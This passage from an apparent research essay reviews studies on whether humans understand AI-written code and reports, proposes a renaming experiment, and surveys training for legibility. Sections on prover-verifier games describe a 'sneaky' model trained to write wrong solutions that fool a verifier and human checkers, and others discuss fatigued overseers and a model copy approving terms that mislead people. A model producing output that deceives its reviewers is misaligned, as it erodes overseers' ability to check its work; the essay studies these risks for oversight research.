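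The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did about as well as the others, apparently because they started with better code but understood it less. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of students' first versions, those who had used the agent did worse.

Two other experiments also found little or no loss of comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people worked on an existing program and then answered questions about it. They scored 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without it, a small difference compared with the spread between participants. Copilot halved the time they needed for the first task. Neither group had the advantage of having written the existing program. Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. But in another experiment,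 52 developers learned an unfamiliar library, and those who used AI did worse on a quiz.

### When somebody else takes over the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to work with. In an experiment with 151 participants, some developers worked on a Java program with AI assistants and others without, and new developers then built on the results. The new developers took about as long in both cases, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. When the first developer was a habitual AI user who knew Java well, the researchers' model predicted that the next developer's tests would cover about one percentage point more of the code, a negligible gain.

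This is the best evidence here that AI-assisted code is not generally harder for the next person to work with. But the assistants are now old, and the developers who used them could tidy up the code before handing it on. The measures could also miss a misreading that didn't slow the new developer down or lower the quality of the next version, as when someone misunderstands `active_accounts` but still quickly writes neat code that uses it.

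*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compares human-written and AI-written code for 2,735 programming problems. It reports that the two were about equally readable overall but had different kinds of readability problems. A model scored the code, so this result doesn't show what people understood.

### Does it matter who reviewers think wrote the code?

Reviewers may read code differently because they believe that AI wrote it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same code with different labels. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used only code written by people but labelled some of it as AI-generated. The study tracked reviewers' eyes and found that the label led them to spend more time but not to look more closely.

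*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports that telling reviewers whether the programmer had used AI did not bias their ratings of the code, but the programmer's seniority did. Each person reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. AI had actually written only the piece without bugs, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers catch fewer bugs in AI-written code.

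*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists other experiments with labels, including one in which 385 developers had to accept or reject correct and incorrect changes. These experiments are useful for studying trust, but they can't show whether the names AI chooses mislead people, because the names stay the same whichever label the reviewer sees.

Records of real reviews contain code from both people and agents, and it can be hard to tell which is which. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) had to remove 1,044 changes from a collection of supposedly human work because agents or other automated accounts had written them. It also removed over 1,100 review comments that people hadn't written.

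Readers can be wrong about this too. One participant in Oertel and colleagues' study said that human-written code was easier to understand, but gave as an example the unseen function, which a model had written.

### Comments make people copy more

Comments are the part of a program most like ordinary prose, so they might help a reader who didn't write the code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether comments make people more willing to use AI-written code. They asked 173 programmers to solve a short JavaScript problem alone in at most ten minutes, then showed them a solution by GPT-4, with or without comments. Participants could copy as much of the solution as they liked.

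The researchers measured copying by how closely each person's final code resembled GPT-4's. People copied more when GPT-4's code had comments. Expertise did not significantly affect how much people copied or how much the comments influenced them. Judging by the published statistics, comments and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in copying.

Li and colleagues suggest that comments help beginners understand the code, while experts may take them as a sign of quality. But they did not measure understanding. All of GPT-4's solutions were correct, so it was reasonable to copy them. We therefore can't tell whether comments would have persuaded people to accept mistakes.

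They cite research by Börstler and Paech in which even poor comments made people think code was more readable. Among the 27 students who used the agent to build the game, those whose code had a smaller share of comments understood it better. That analysis was exploratory, and the agent may have commented more on complicated code. Still, comments may make a reviewer more confident without helping her understand the code.

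### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

The experiments used short programs, so they provide little evidence about reviewers with too much to read. Other research studies the problem in workplaces. For example, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company with a "2x" mandate. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about reviewing AI-written changes, cautions that its findings concern what reviewers perceive rather than what they do.

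*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies design agents makes this worse over time, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and results faster than anyone can properly check them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. The overseer gets tired of approving and stops paying close attention. She also does less of the work herself, so she loses the skills she would need to spot a mistake.

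The idea that people lose skills in this way comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less prepared its operators are for the rare moments when they have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the process could reinforce itself. If companies treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate models, a tired overseer who approves anything fluent will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful checking even less likely.

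This is a position paper without a new experiment. It draws on research into automation, studies of people who rely too much on AI, developers' accounts of their own work, and a study of brain activity during essay writing. According to Oertel and colleagues, the essay study had 54 participants, but only 18 remained for the final session. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on overseeing AI as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, which is a reason to be careful about applying that research to reviewers at work.

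Very little of the evidence is about whether people understand what they read. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. They also cite a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan. These people may have understood the words but trusted them too much. The paper does not discuss names in code.

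Oertel and colleagues' experiment is a weak test of whether using AI makes people worse at checking code. Participants who had used AI more for coding were not significantly slower at finding the planted mistakes. But all participants rated their own experience, and using a chatbot is not the same as supervising an agent for months.

Regular use could both help and hurt a reviewer's understanding, since she may learn an agent's terms but gradually pay less attention to its code. This is speculation, but if tired reviewers approve names that merely sound right, and those approvals shape training, models could learn to choose plausible names over accurate ones.

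### Did anyone misread the code without noticing?

These experiments give only indirect evidence of misreading. Martin-Lopez and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong, so their scores don't distinguish a confident mistake from a wrong guess. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants didn't know how many mistakes there were to find. Someone who missed one may have thought the code was correct, or suspected a problem and given up.

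The marks on correct code are more informative. In the unseen functions, 17 of 134 marks were on correct code, compared with 3 of 127 in functions that participants had written alone. Some of the people who marked correct code had presumably misunderstood it, although others may have been guessing.

People had some idea of how well they understood their code. Before the search for mistakes, 33 participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5, and each extra point went with about 20% less time per mistake found. This suggests a reviewer's doubts are worth taking seriously. But 17 of the 33 gave the highest rating to their understanding of the code they had written with AI. A single rating for a whole function also can't reveal a misunderstanding of one word in it, since a reviewer who got `active_accounts` wrong could sincerely give herself a 5.

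None of these experiments changed only the names in a program. Researchers have done that with human-written code, and plausible names such as `searchChars` misled some experienced developers. Researchers don't yet know whether names chosen by AI mislead developers more often than names chosen by people.

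## How could a loss of legibility be measured?

The most direct way to measure a loss of legibility would be to give people code or reports they had no part in writing, ask them questions with known answers, and record how sure they are of each answer. If successive AI models did the same tasks, and similar readers were confidently wrong more often about each new model's work, legibility would be falling. Counting long words or repeated phrases is much easier, but it can't detect misreadings, because a misleading name can be short, common and used consistently.

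### Formulas and counts

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from a few features that a computer can count. The traditional ones commonly use word length and sentence length, as *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) explains. One of the best known, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, is

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

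A higher score means an easier text. Here is the score for two sentences that report the same thing, one of them using the simulated towns' term for independent reviewers:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold hands checked it. | 4 | 4 | 118 |
| Three independent reviewers examined it. | 5 | 12 | −1 |

By this formula, the first sentence is extremely easy and the second is nearly unreadable, but most outsiders would understand only the second. A longer passage would give a steadier score but wouldn't solve this problem, because the formula counts syllables regardless of what the words mean.

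*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 popular readability measures, and six newer ones based on language models, with people's judgements of English texts. Four of the newer measures consistently ranked in the top four for agreement with those judgements, while the best traditional measure ranked between eighth and ninth on average. People's judgements also depended on a text's topic and how much information it contained, which word and sentence lengths don't capture.

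The legibility of code is also hard to measure. *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) reviews experiments by Scalabrino and colleagues in which none of 121 measures calculated from code correlated strongly with how well people understood it. Counts of naming styles on GitHub can show that names have changed, and translating a model's sentences into Japanese and back can suggest that the model could have written them more plainly, but neither method shows that anyone misunderstood the names or sentences.

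A language model can also calculate how surprising each word in a piece of code is. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) reports that the average surprise over a whole snippet does not match how well people understand it, but cites evidence that surprise at individual words goes with signs of confusion in readers' eye movements and brain activity. Measuring surprise word by word could help find phrases that make readers stop. It could miss a predictable name like `active_accounts`, which people can misread without stopping.

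### Overlap between descriptions

Another measure is how far a writer keeps to the same words for the same thing. Zeng and colleagues calculated this for their basket games as

RLOᵢ = |*T*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *T*ᵢ| / |*T*ᵢ|

where RLO stands for relative lexical overlap, *T*ᵢ is the list of content words in round *i*'s description of a basket, and *T*ᵢ₋₁ is the list from the round before. The top line counts the words that the two lists share, and the bottom line counts all the words in the new description, so the result runs from 0 to 1.

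Suppose an agent's first note mentions "the stale renewal request" and its next note calls the same thing "the stale request". Both content words in the new description come from the old one, so the overlap is 2/2, or 1. If the next note says "the stale job" instead, the overlap is 1/2. The score falls when a word is changed but not when one is dropped. This is useful because a reader who sees "job" may look for a second record. Imai and colleagues used a related measure, the word novelty rate, which counts words a speaker has added or replaced but not those dropped.

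Consistency doesn't guarantee understanding, though. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played the basket game, their overlap stayed at 60% or more while their accuracy fell. Their descriptions were long and changed little, so Zeng and colleagues interpret overlap together with length. An agent that used "active" for "not closed" in every file would score a perfect 1 but could mislead every new reader.

Measuring this also requires deciding which words refer to the same thing. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to pick out the descriptions, and its choices matched people's fairly well in a check on similar conversations. Imai and colleagues used fixed rules, which almost never picked out the wrong text but missed 45% of the descriptions. Matching words would probably be harder in a large program, where two words for the same thing, such as "request" and "job", might be in different files.

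### Asking readers how hard it was

Researchers can ask readers how easy they found something to understand. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues tested this and other measures in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026). They had five professional engineers rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand. The engineers saw each other's reasons and could revise their rankings over three rounds, and by the end they largely agreed. Then 44 students read the same methods and rated their difficulty. The students' ratings correlated with the engineers' ranking at 0.50, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

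The main weakness of ratings is that people can't report a misunderstanding they haven't noticed. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Scalabrino and colleagues, whose 63 participants gave 444 assessments of Java methods. Participants said they had understood the method in 69.5% of cases, but they answered at least half of the questions about it correctly in only 50.2%. So in at least 19% of cases, participants said they had understood a method but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and a study that relied on ratings would have counted those cases as successes.

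Readability ratings and comprehension tests can also give different results. Chin and Holmes describe an experiment in which comments made code seem more readable but didn't improve comprehension, and a replication that found the reverse.

### Questions with known answers

How well a test measures legibility depends on its questions, because some can be answered without understanding the code. One of the code methods in Arvan and colleagues' experiment checks whether a project name is valid. The students had to say what it would return for the input `al_`, which meant working through the rules. They also had to say whether `MAX_NAME_LENGTH` appeared in a condition, which they could do by scanning for those letters.

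The time students took to work out outputs correlated with the engineers' ranking at 0.86, the best result of the 14 measures. The time they took to write a summary of the method correlated at 0.71. For questions like the one about `MAX_NAME_LENGTH`, the correlation was −0.21 for time and −0.37 for accuracy, so those questions apparently measured something other than understanding. With only eight methods, the top five correlations were the only statistically significant ones.

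Arvan and colleagues recommend timing people as they answer questions about outputs. Timing makes sense for measuring difficulty, which is what the engineers ranked, but it could miss misreadings. A reviewer who takes "active" in its usual sense, when the code uses it differently, will finish quickly because the code seems easy. Slow readers may also be more careful. In Scalabrino and colleagues' experiments, professionals took longer than students and understood more.

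A question can reveal a misreading only if a reader's answer depends on how she interprets the name. For `active_accounts`, researchers could ask: "A customer last logged in six years ago and has never closed her account. Will she get a renewal notice?" They can find the right answer by running the code. Asking what "active" means would work less well, because readers would learn that the word may be a problem. For the same reason, most questions should be about parts of the code where nothing is misleading. Readers should also be able to answer "I can't tell from this", since a reviewer who knows she needs to open another file hasn't misread anything.

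Time is still worth recording, because accuracy can stay the same while the work gets harder. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people scored 3.22 out of 4 on questions about code with AI help and 3.23 without it, but their reactions in a test of mental workload were 11.2% slower with the help.

### Why confident wrong answers matter most

A reviewer who has doubts can open another file, run the code or ask the agent, but one who feels sure will probably approve it. Here are invented results for 100 answers about the work of two models:

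| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 76 |
| Not right, and unsure | 25 | 6 |
| Wrong and confident | 5 | 18 |

If reviewers look further whenever they are unsure, and always find the right answer when they do, they will still be wrong 5 times about the older model's work and 18 times about the newer model's. They spend more time on the older model's work, but they catch more of their mistakes. Measuring only their accuracy before they look further would make the newer model seem easier to understand.

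Programmers can be just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged AI-written statements of what should be true after a function has run. They recognised 73.9% of the correct statements but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. For one function, 92% of participants recognised the correct statement but only 10% recognised the incorrect one. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether participants were right or wrong.

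Researchers therefore need a confidence rating for every answer so that they can count the confident wrong answers. They should decide in advance what counts as confident. They could instead ask, "Would you approve this without looking further?", which is closer to the decision a reviewer has to make.

### A proposed study

The following proposal would separate the effect of the names that AI chooses from everything else about its code.

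1. Researchers choose about 50 programming tasks from projects that the readers won't know. Each task should involve ideas particular to its project, such as which accounts count as active. Standard algorithms are unsuitable because readers may recognise them whatever the names are.
2. Several successive models from one company do every task, and so do experienced programmers. Each produces the code and a description of the change. The researchers keep only the tasks on which everybody's code passes the same tests.
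3. People outside the project make a second version of every artifact with new names. They don't know who wrote the original. They can read and run all the code, but they may change only identifiers and any coined terms in the comments and description.
4. Programmers who don't know the project or the author each read a random selection of artifacts, never more than one for the same task.
5. The readers answer questions about what the code does and rate their confidence in each answer. The researchers also record how long they take.

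The two versions of an artifact behave the same and differ only in their names, so a difference in scores should come from the names. The programmers' code needs a renamed version too, because new names might help readers no matter who wrote the code.

Outsiders are a good choice for the rewriting because people on the project may no longer notice which of its terms are strange. But outsiders can make mistakes too. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that names which look fine to researchers may mislead their participants. Somebody who knows the project should therefore check that the new names are accurate, and a few readers should try them before the main test.

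The readers shouldn't know who wrote each piece, because they might read an AI's code more or less carefully than a colleague's. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) suggests an experiment on that difference, but here it would distract from measuring legibility. Some readers will guess anyway, so the researchers should ask them at the end who they think wrote each piece.

### A worked example

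Suppose the study gives these results, which are invented:

| | Original names | Rewritten names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's code | 62% right | 74% right | up 12 points |
| People's code | 76% right | 75% right | down 1 point |
| Gap | 14 points | 1 point | down 13 points |

With the original names, readers score 14 points lower on AI's code than on human-written code. With the new names, they score 1 point lower, so names account for 13 of the 14 points. If the new names had instead raised scores on both kinds of code by 12 points, the gap would still be 14, and the improvement would probably show that the rewriters were good at naming things, not that AI was unusually bad at it.

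The 13 points could still be partly luck. If each cell of the table contains *n* independent answers and *p* is the proportion that are right, the standard error of the 13-point result is

SE = √[ Σ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ]

with the sum taken over all four cells. For 200 answers per cell, this gives about 6.3 points. The 95% interval runs roughly two standard errors either way, from about 1 point to 25, so the effect of names could be trivial or enormous. With 400 answers per cell, the standard error is about 4.5 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 22.

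These figures are too optimistic if each reader answers several questions, because careful readers tend to get more of them right than careless ones. If each reader answers all their questions in a single cell, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of questions per reader and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's answers. With eight questions each and a correlation of 0.1, 4.5 points becomes about 5.8. Letting each reader see all four kinds of artifact would help, since careful readers would then raise all four scores rather than just one.

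Tasks vary as well as readers, so collecting more answers about the same few tasks only helps up to a point. Chin and Holmes note that earlier experiments showed each participant at most 16 pieces of code. The Java methods in their data average 450 characters, and the average for a random set of 16 would have a standard error of 134 characters, so two small sets of tasks could differ a lot by chance. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* uses a statistical model that gives every reader and every snippet its own baseline, which would suit this study too.

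The example shows a problem with one model's names. To show a loss, researchers would have to find that the problem has grown. Suppose readers scored 68% on an earlier model's code and 74% after renaming. Renaming would raise scores by 6 points for the earlier model and 12 for the later one. With 400 answers per cell, the standard error of the 6-point difference between these gains would be about 4.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study would need more than 900 answers per cell for that difference to equal two standard errors.

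The same calculation works for confident wrong answers, and overseers should give those results more weight. New names might leave accuracy at 62% but make readers unsure about most of the answers they would otherwise have gotten confidently wrong, which would be an improvement.

### Length, comments and other confounders

AI's code might be harder to understand simply because it is longer. Chin and Holmes examined 604,000 methods from 49 large projects and found that longer methods also scored higher on other measures researchers use to predict difficulty. Length had an *r*² of 0.91 with the number of characters, 0.86 with the number of identifiers, and 0.71 with the number of paths through the code. An experiment that seems to show the effect of one of these measures may therefore be showing the effect of length. Among the students who used an agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment,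 those whose code had fewer lines understood it better.

Length can't explain the 12-point improvement in the example, because the two versions have the same number of lines. Length may still affect how much names matter, since a longer program contains more names to misread. The researchers should therefore compare short artifacts with long ones.

Chin and Holmes assumed that reviewers understood the code they approved and did not test this, but an overseer can't make that assumption. Chin and Holmes also left out the quality of names because they considered it too subjective to count across so many projects.

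They did count comments, and found them mostly in longer and more complex methods. Even among methods of the same length, those with comments tended to be more complex. A simple comparison could therefore make comments look harmful when programmers had only added them where the code was hard. In the proposed study, a comment might explain what a name leaves out, or it might repeat the name's misleading word. The main test should keep the comments, because a real reviewer would see them, and a smaller group could read copies without them.

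Giving every model the same tasks also keeps differences in task difficulty from distorting the results. People give newer models harder jobs, so a comparison of everyday model writing from 2025 and 2027 could show a fall in understanding even if the names were just as good. The drawback is that tasks the oldest model can do will be easier than much of today's work.

Knowledge of the project matters because a reader who works at the company may already know that "active" means "not closed" there. Arvan and colleagues asked students about relevant background, such as trigonometry for a method that calculates angles, and those who knew more wrote somewhat better summaries. A study should mainly test newcomers, but it could also test people from the project. If those people do well where newcomers fail, the code depends on knowledge that it doesn't supply.

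Finally, readers may grow used to AI's style. Scores could then rise from year to year even if the writing stayed the same, which could hide a real decline in the writing. To check for this, the researchers could keep the first year's artifacts and give them to new readers every year. If scores on the old artifacts rise, the readers have changed. The old set should include the code written by people, since programmers may pick up AI's habits, which would change the human baseline too. Readers also adapt within a session. The students in Arvan and colleagues' study worked faster as they went on, with no loss of accuracy, so each reader should get the artifacts in a different order.

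### Could AI models replace the readers?

Testing people is slow and expensive, whereas a model could answer thousands of questions overnight. But a model is a good substitute only if it makes the same comprehension errors people do.

Rong and colleagues tested this by giving Scalabrino and colleagues' questions to nine older models, including GPT-4o. They calculated how often a model would score a method people had understood above one they hadn't. Guessing would give 50%, and the models' results ranged from 47% to 59%.

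Rong and colleagues report that the models matched professional developers much more closely. GPT-4o scored 86.4% on a measure called F1, but it had labelled every method as understandable, and it scored well because the professionals had understood most of them. On the stricter measure, the best result for professionals was 74%, with the most favourable cut-off. Telling the models to answer as if they were students did not reliably bring their results closer to the students'.

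Models can also be biased towards AI-written code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), all the models acting as judges underestimated how often human-written code was correct, perhaps because it was less natural to them than model-written code. If AI readers had the same bias when answering questions, they could make the gap in the worked example look smaller than it is. Different features may also help AI readers than help people. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) cites research in which formatting meant for people did not help models, although clear structure did.

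### When models understand less than people

In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models as overhearers. They used previously unpublished recordings from 2001 of ten pairs of students matching pictures of baskets and dogs. The students had placed every picture correctly. Seven models read the transcripts and tried to pick out the same ten pictures from a set of 13.

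Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average accuracy of any model in any round, at 76.5%, and the open models never got above 43%. In Schober and Clark's tangram experiment, human overhearers who listened from the start got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. The models did not improve consistently over the rounds, and giving them the correct answers after each round made no significant difference.

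The comparison with people is indirect, because nobody asked human overhearers to match these baskets and dogs. Some of the models' errors also had little to do with language. GPT-4o did significantly better when the three extra pictures were removed, and 16 points better on dogs when it was given one description at a time. When it was given all four rounds at once, its accuracy on baskets in the last round fell by 26 points, so it may have been losing track of the material. Newer models might do much better.

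A model that follows people's conversations this poorly would be a bad substitute for a human reader of human writing, because it would mark text as unclear when a person would have understood it.

### When models understand more than people

With AI's writing, the error could go the other way, because a model might understand another model's terms better than a person would. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) gives a small example. The researchers trained a new word for Gemma, a small Google model, so that using the word to ask for an answer produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one suggestion was "lack". This seemed odd, but *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts that adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question made the replies substantially shorter.

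The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. A person would have little idea what "give me a lack answer" meant, but Gemma responded as though "lack" meant "short". This informal experiment used one small model, so it doesn't show that different models share such meanings. But the agents on OpenAI's message board often understood each other's compressed messages at once, and two copies of GPT-5 did far better at the tangram game than GPT-5 did with people. If a company had a second copy of its model check whether the first copy's report was clear, the second copy could approve a term like "cold hands" that would puzzle or mislead an investigator.

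Using a model from a different company may reduce this risk, but the two models could have learned the same terms from similar training data. A safer test would be to ask people and models the same questions about a sample of the artifacts and compare their answers one by one. The most useful cases would be those where the models are right and the people are confidently wrong.

A model might also be right because it ignored the names and worked through the code, which a busy reviewer may not do. Researchers could rule this out by showing models and people only the agent's description of the change. If models still understood a term that people got wrong, the term probably means more to models than to people.

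## What makes AI-written work easier for people to read, and what does it cost?

Training can make a model's writing easier for people to understand if the reward depends on whether a reader succeeds. In experiments so far, this has often made the model somewhat less accurate or removed some detail that an outsider might need. Teams can also use glossaries, naming rules and controlled language, but researchers have hardly tested these on people who read AI-written work.

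### Learning to shorten from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, taught two small open models, Gemma and Llama, to form conceptual pacts. They used software to find phrases in 2,000 television scripts that referred to the same thing. From these they built about 21,000 pairs of lines that differed only in how they named it. An invented example shows which line the model had to prefer:

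| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | "the man who runs the bakery" | "the baker" |
| Later mention | "the baker" | "the man who runs the bakery" |

The pairs for first mentions taught the models not to use a short name before their partner had heard the full description.

The researchers first trained the models to put a special marker before each repeated mention, with a penalty that kept the rest of their output close to what it had been. They then trained the models to make the preferred lines more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

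In the test, a reference game without pictures, the model described one of four everyday objects without naming it, and GPT-4o-mini had to pick it out. For a dustpan, an acceptable clue was "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into". Each object came up six times. Gemma's clues shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%, while GPT-4o-mini's choices became more accurate. Without the training, clues often grew longer. People's clues shrank to 17 characters, but that figure excludes about a third of the players, who kept changing their descriptions.

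The trained models also referred to things more concisely in a second task, in which they completed an adviser's replies to questions on subjects such as social security. The trained Gemma was more concise than the original Gemma in 121 cases and less concise in 45, with most of the rest tied. Training barely changed the models' general abilities. But GPT-4o judged only how concise the phrases were, and no person had to understand them in either task.

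A reviewer may also start reading long after something is first mentioned. An agent with this training would describe it fully once, then use its short name in a final report to a reader who never saw the description.

### Rewarding a model when its listener succeeds

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru and colleagues had models practise with each other instead of learning from scripts. A version of Gemma wrote four descriptions of a picture, and a second model used each one to choose among four pictures. Training favoured the shortest description that led the second model to the right picture over all longer descriptions and all that failed.

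The researchers then tested Gemma with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end of a game, people responded faster to this model than to one trained for success alone.

People chose correctly more often with messages from the model trained for success alone, though these messages were much longer. When the researchers rewarded brevity alone, accuracy fell almost to chance with GPT-5-mini as the listener.

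In one game, the model stopped mentioning kites because they didn't distinguish two of the photographs. This worked for a partner looking at the same four pictures, but it would not help someone searching a large collection for pictures of kites. The researchers also warn that a model could persuade someone to buy a product quickly by leaving out important information.

A similar reward could apply to an agent's report on the renewal notices. Suppose a newcomer has to say whether a customer who has been idle for six years will get one, and the agent can describe the recipients in three ways:

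| Description | Words | Does the newcomer answer correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| active accounts | 2 | No |
| accounts nobody has closed | 4 | Yes |
| accounts that nobody has closed, including ones idle for years | 10 | Yes |

A reward for both success and brevity favours the four-word description. But if training rewards only working code, all three descriptions score equally well, and any length penalty favours "active accounts". The length penalty that taught a small model to drop optional words had the same weakness, because training scored the sentence without testing whether anyone understood it.

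The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes working code as the shared goal of the rewards used to train models to write programs. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary instruction-following training also lacks the cost-sensitive objectives that pacts need.

How clear a description is also depends on the reader. A copy of the agent that had worked on the same project might know what "active" means there, so the two-word description would be clear to the copy but still mislead a newcomer.

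### Solutions that a weaker model can check

OpenAI researchers had already tried using a weaker model as the reader in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They first trained a model to get the right answers to grade-school maths problems, with no reward for clarity. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them. So training can make writing harder to follow even without pressure to be brief.

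The researchers then set up a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger one, the prover, had two roles. In the "helpful" role it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write wrong ones that did. The reward for a solution was

*R* = *s* × *V*′ if *V*′ > 0, and −1 otherwise

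where *V*′ is the verifier's score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The sign *s* is +1 if the solution fits the role (correct when helpful, wrong when sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. After each round, a new verifier learned from the latest solutions as well as earlier ones, which made it harder to fool.

Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often. But the model's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for one trained only for right answers, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

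People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed. In one sneaky solution, the only error was in turning the word problem into an equation, so a reviewer who checked just the arithmetic would have missed it.

The method worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training with a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to judge, and a much smaller one made training unstable. Different settings might have changed these results, but they suggest that the reader used in training should know less than the writer but still be able to follow the work.

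### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learned only to get the right answer, and the translator learned to rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it, without changing the answer. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own and 22.3% for those of a model trained with a version of the older method. But the older method may have done badly partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

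No people read the translations, and the models were small and old. The translator only had to preserve the solver's answer, not its method. For code, the equivalent would be a new description that gives the right result for every test but explains the program wrongly.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models that wrote the reasoning, but it ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped. Magistral Small, one of the most concise, ranked last. But Kimi K2 Thinking, whose reasoning was long and repetitive, ranked first and was also among the four most accurate.

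These texts were private reasoning rather than reports for people, and no people read them, but they show that an accurate model's writing can be useful to a weaker reader. Opus 5.5 also wrote more plainly than Opus 5, apparently without needing more text, so any trade-off for readability may depend on how a company trains its model.

### Glossaries and naming rules

Most teams can't retrain a model, but they can change its instructions. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* recommends prompts as a lightweight way to start improving code. Changing style alone may achieve little, though. Prompting GPT-5 to write humanlike descriptions made them much shorter but only slightly easier for people to understand.

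A project glossary records what words mean on that project. An entry might read:

> **active account:** an account that nobody has closed. The customer may not have used it for years.

The reviewer still has to think to look it up, so it could help more if the agent reads the glossary before it starts and explains the term whenever it writes for newcomers. Better still, the team could rename the function `accounts_not_closed`, so nobody needs the entry.

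Nobody seems to have tested whether a glossary reduces misreadings of AI-written code. Studies of the instruction files that agents read have measured other things, such as speed. The Agentic AI Foundation describes one by Lulla and colleagues, in which the median agent finished about 29% faster with such a file. This doesn't show that the code was better or that anyone understood it.

Software can enforce rules about names. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes the results of pylint, a program that checks Python code for defects and poor style, in the reward for training a model. The rest of the reward involves no human reader and depends on whether the code is in the right format, parses, resembles a known solution and passes its tests.

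A style checker would accept both `average_without_extremes` and the misleading `average_of_valid_scores`. A team could add a rule to reject "active" in new names, but it would catch only words that somebody already knows are risky. Experiments have shown that names affect understanding, but they have not tested whether automatic naming rules prevent misreadings.

### English for aircraft mechanics

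Simplified Technical English is a controlled language with a restricted vocabulary and grammar. The aerospace industry developed it for maintenance manuals. According to Maintworld's *The Role of Simplified Technical English in Aviation Maintenance*, the first guide appeared in 1986 and contained writing rules and a controlled dictionary.

By August 2026, people were putting Simplified Technical English in their instructions for AI agents, as *Humanising LLM Outputs is Dumb* (Mehta, 2026) notes. *Make it readable*, from the newsletter Ben's Bites, recommends one line telling the model to always use this style and another telling it to talk to the user as if they had ADHD. It describes the output as "10x better" with both instructions, so this impression doesn't show what Simplified Technical English does by itself.

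L1nefeed's *ASD-STE100 Claude Code Output Style* gives fuller instructions. It tells the agent to use each word with only one meaning in a response, put no more than three nouns in a row, and not leave out words to save space. These rules target some of the dense phrasing in recent models' prose. The agent must still copy identifiers exactly, so `active_accounts` would stay unchanged.

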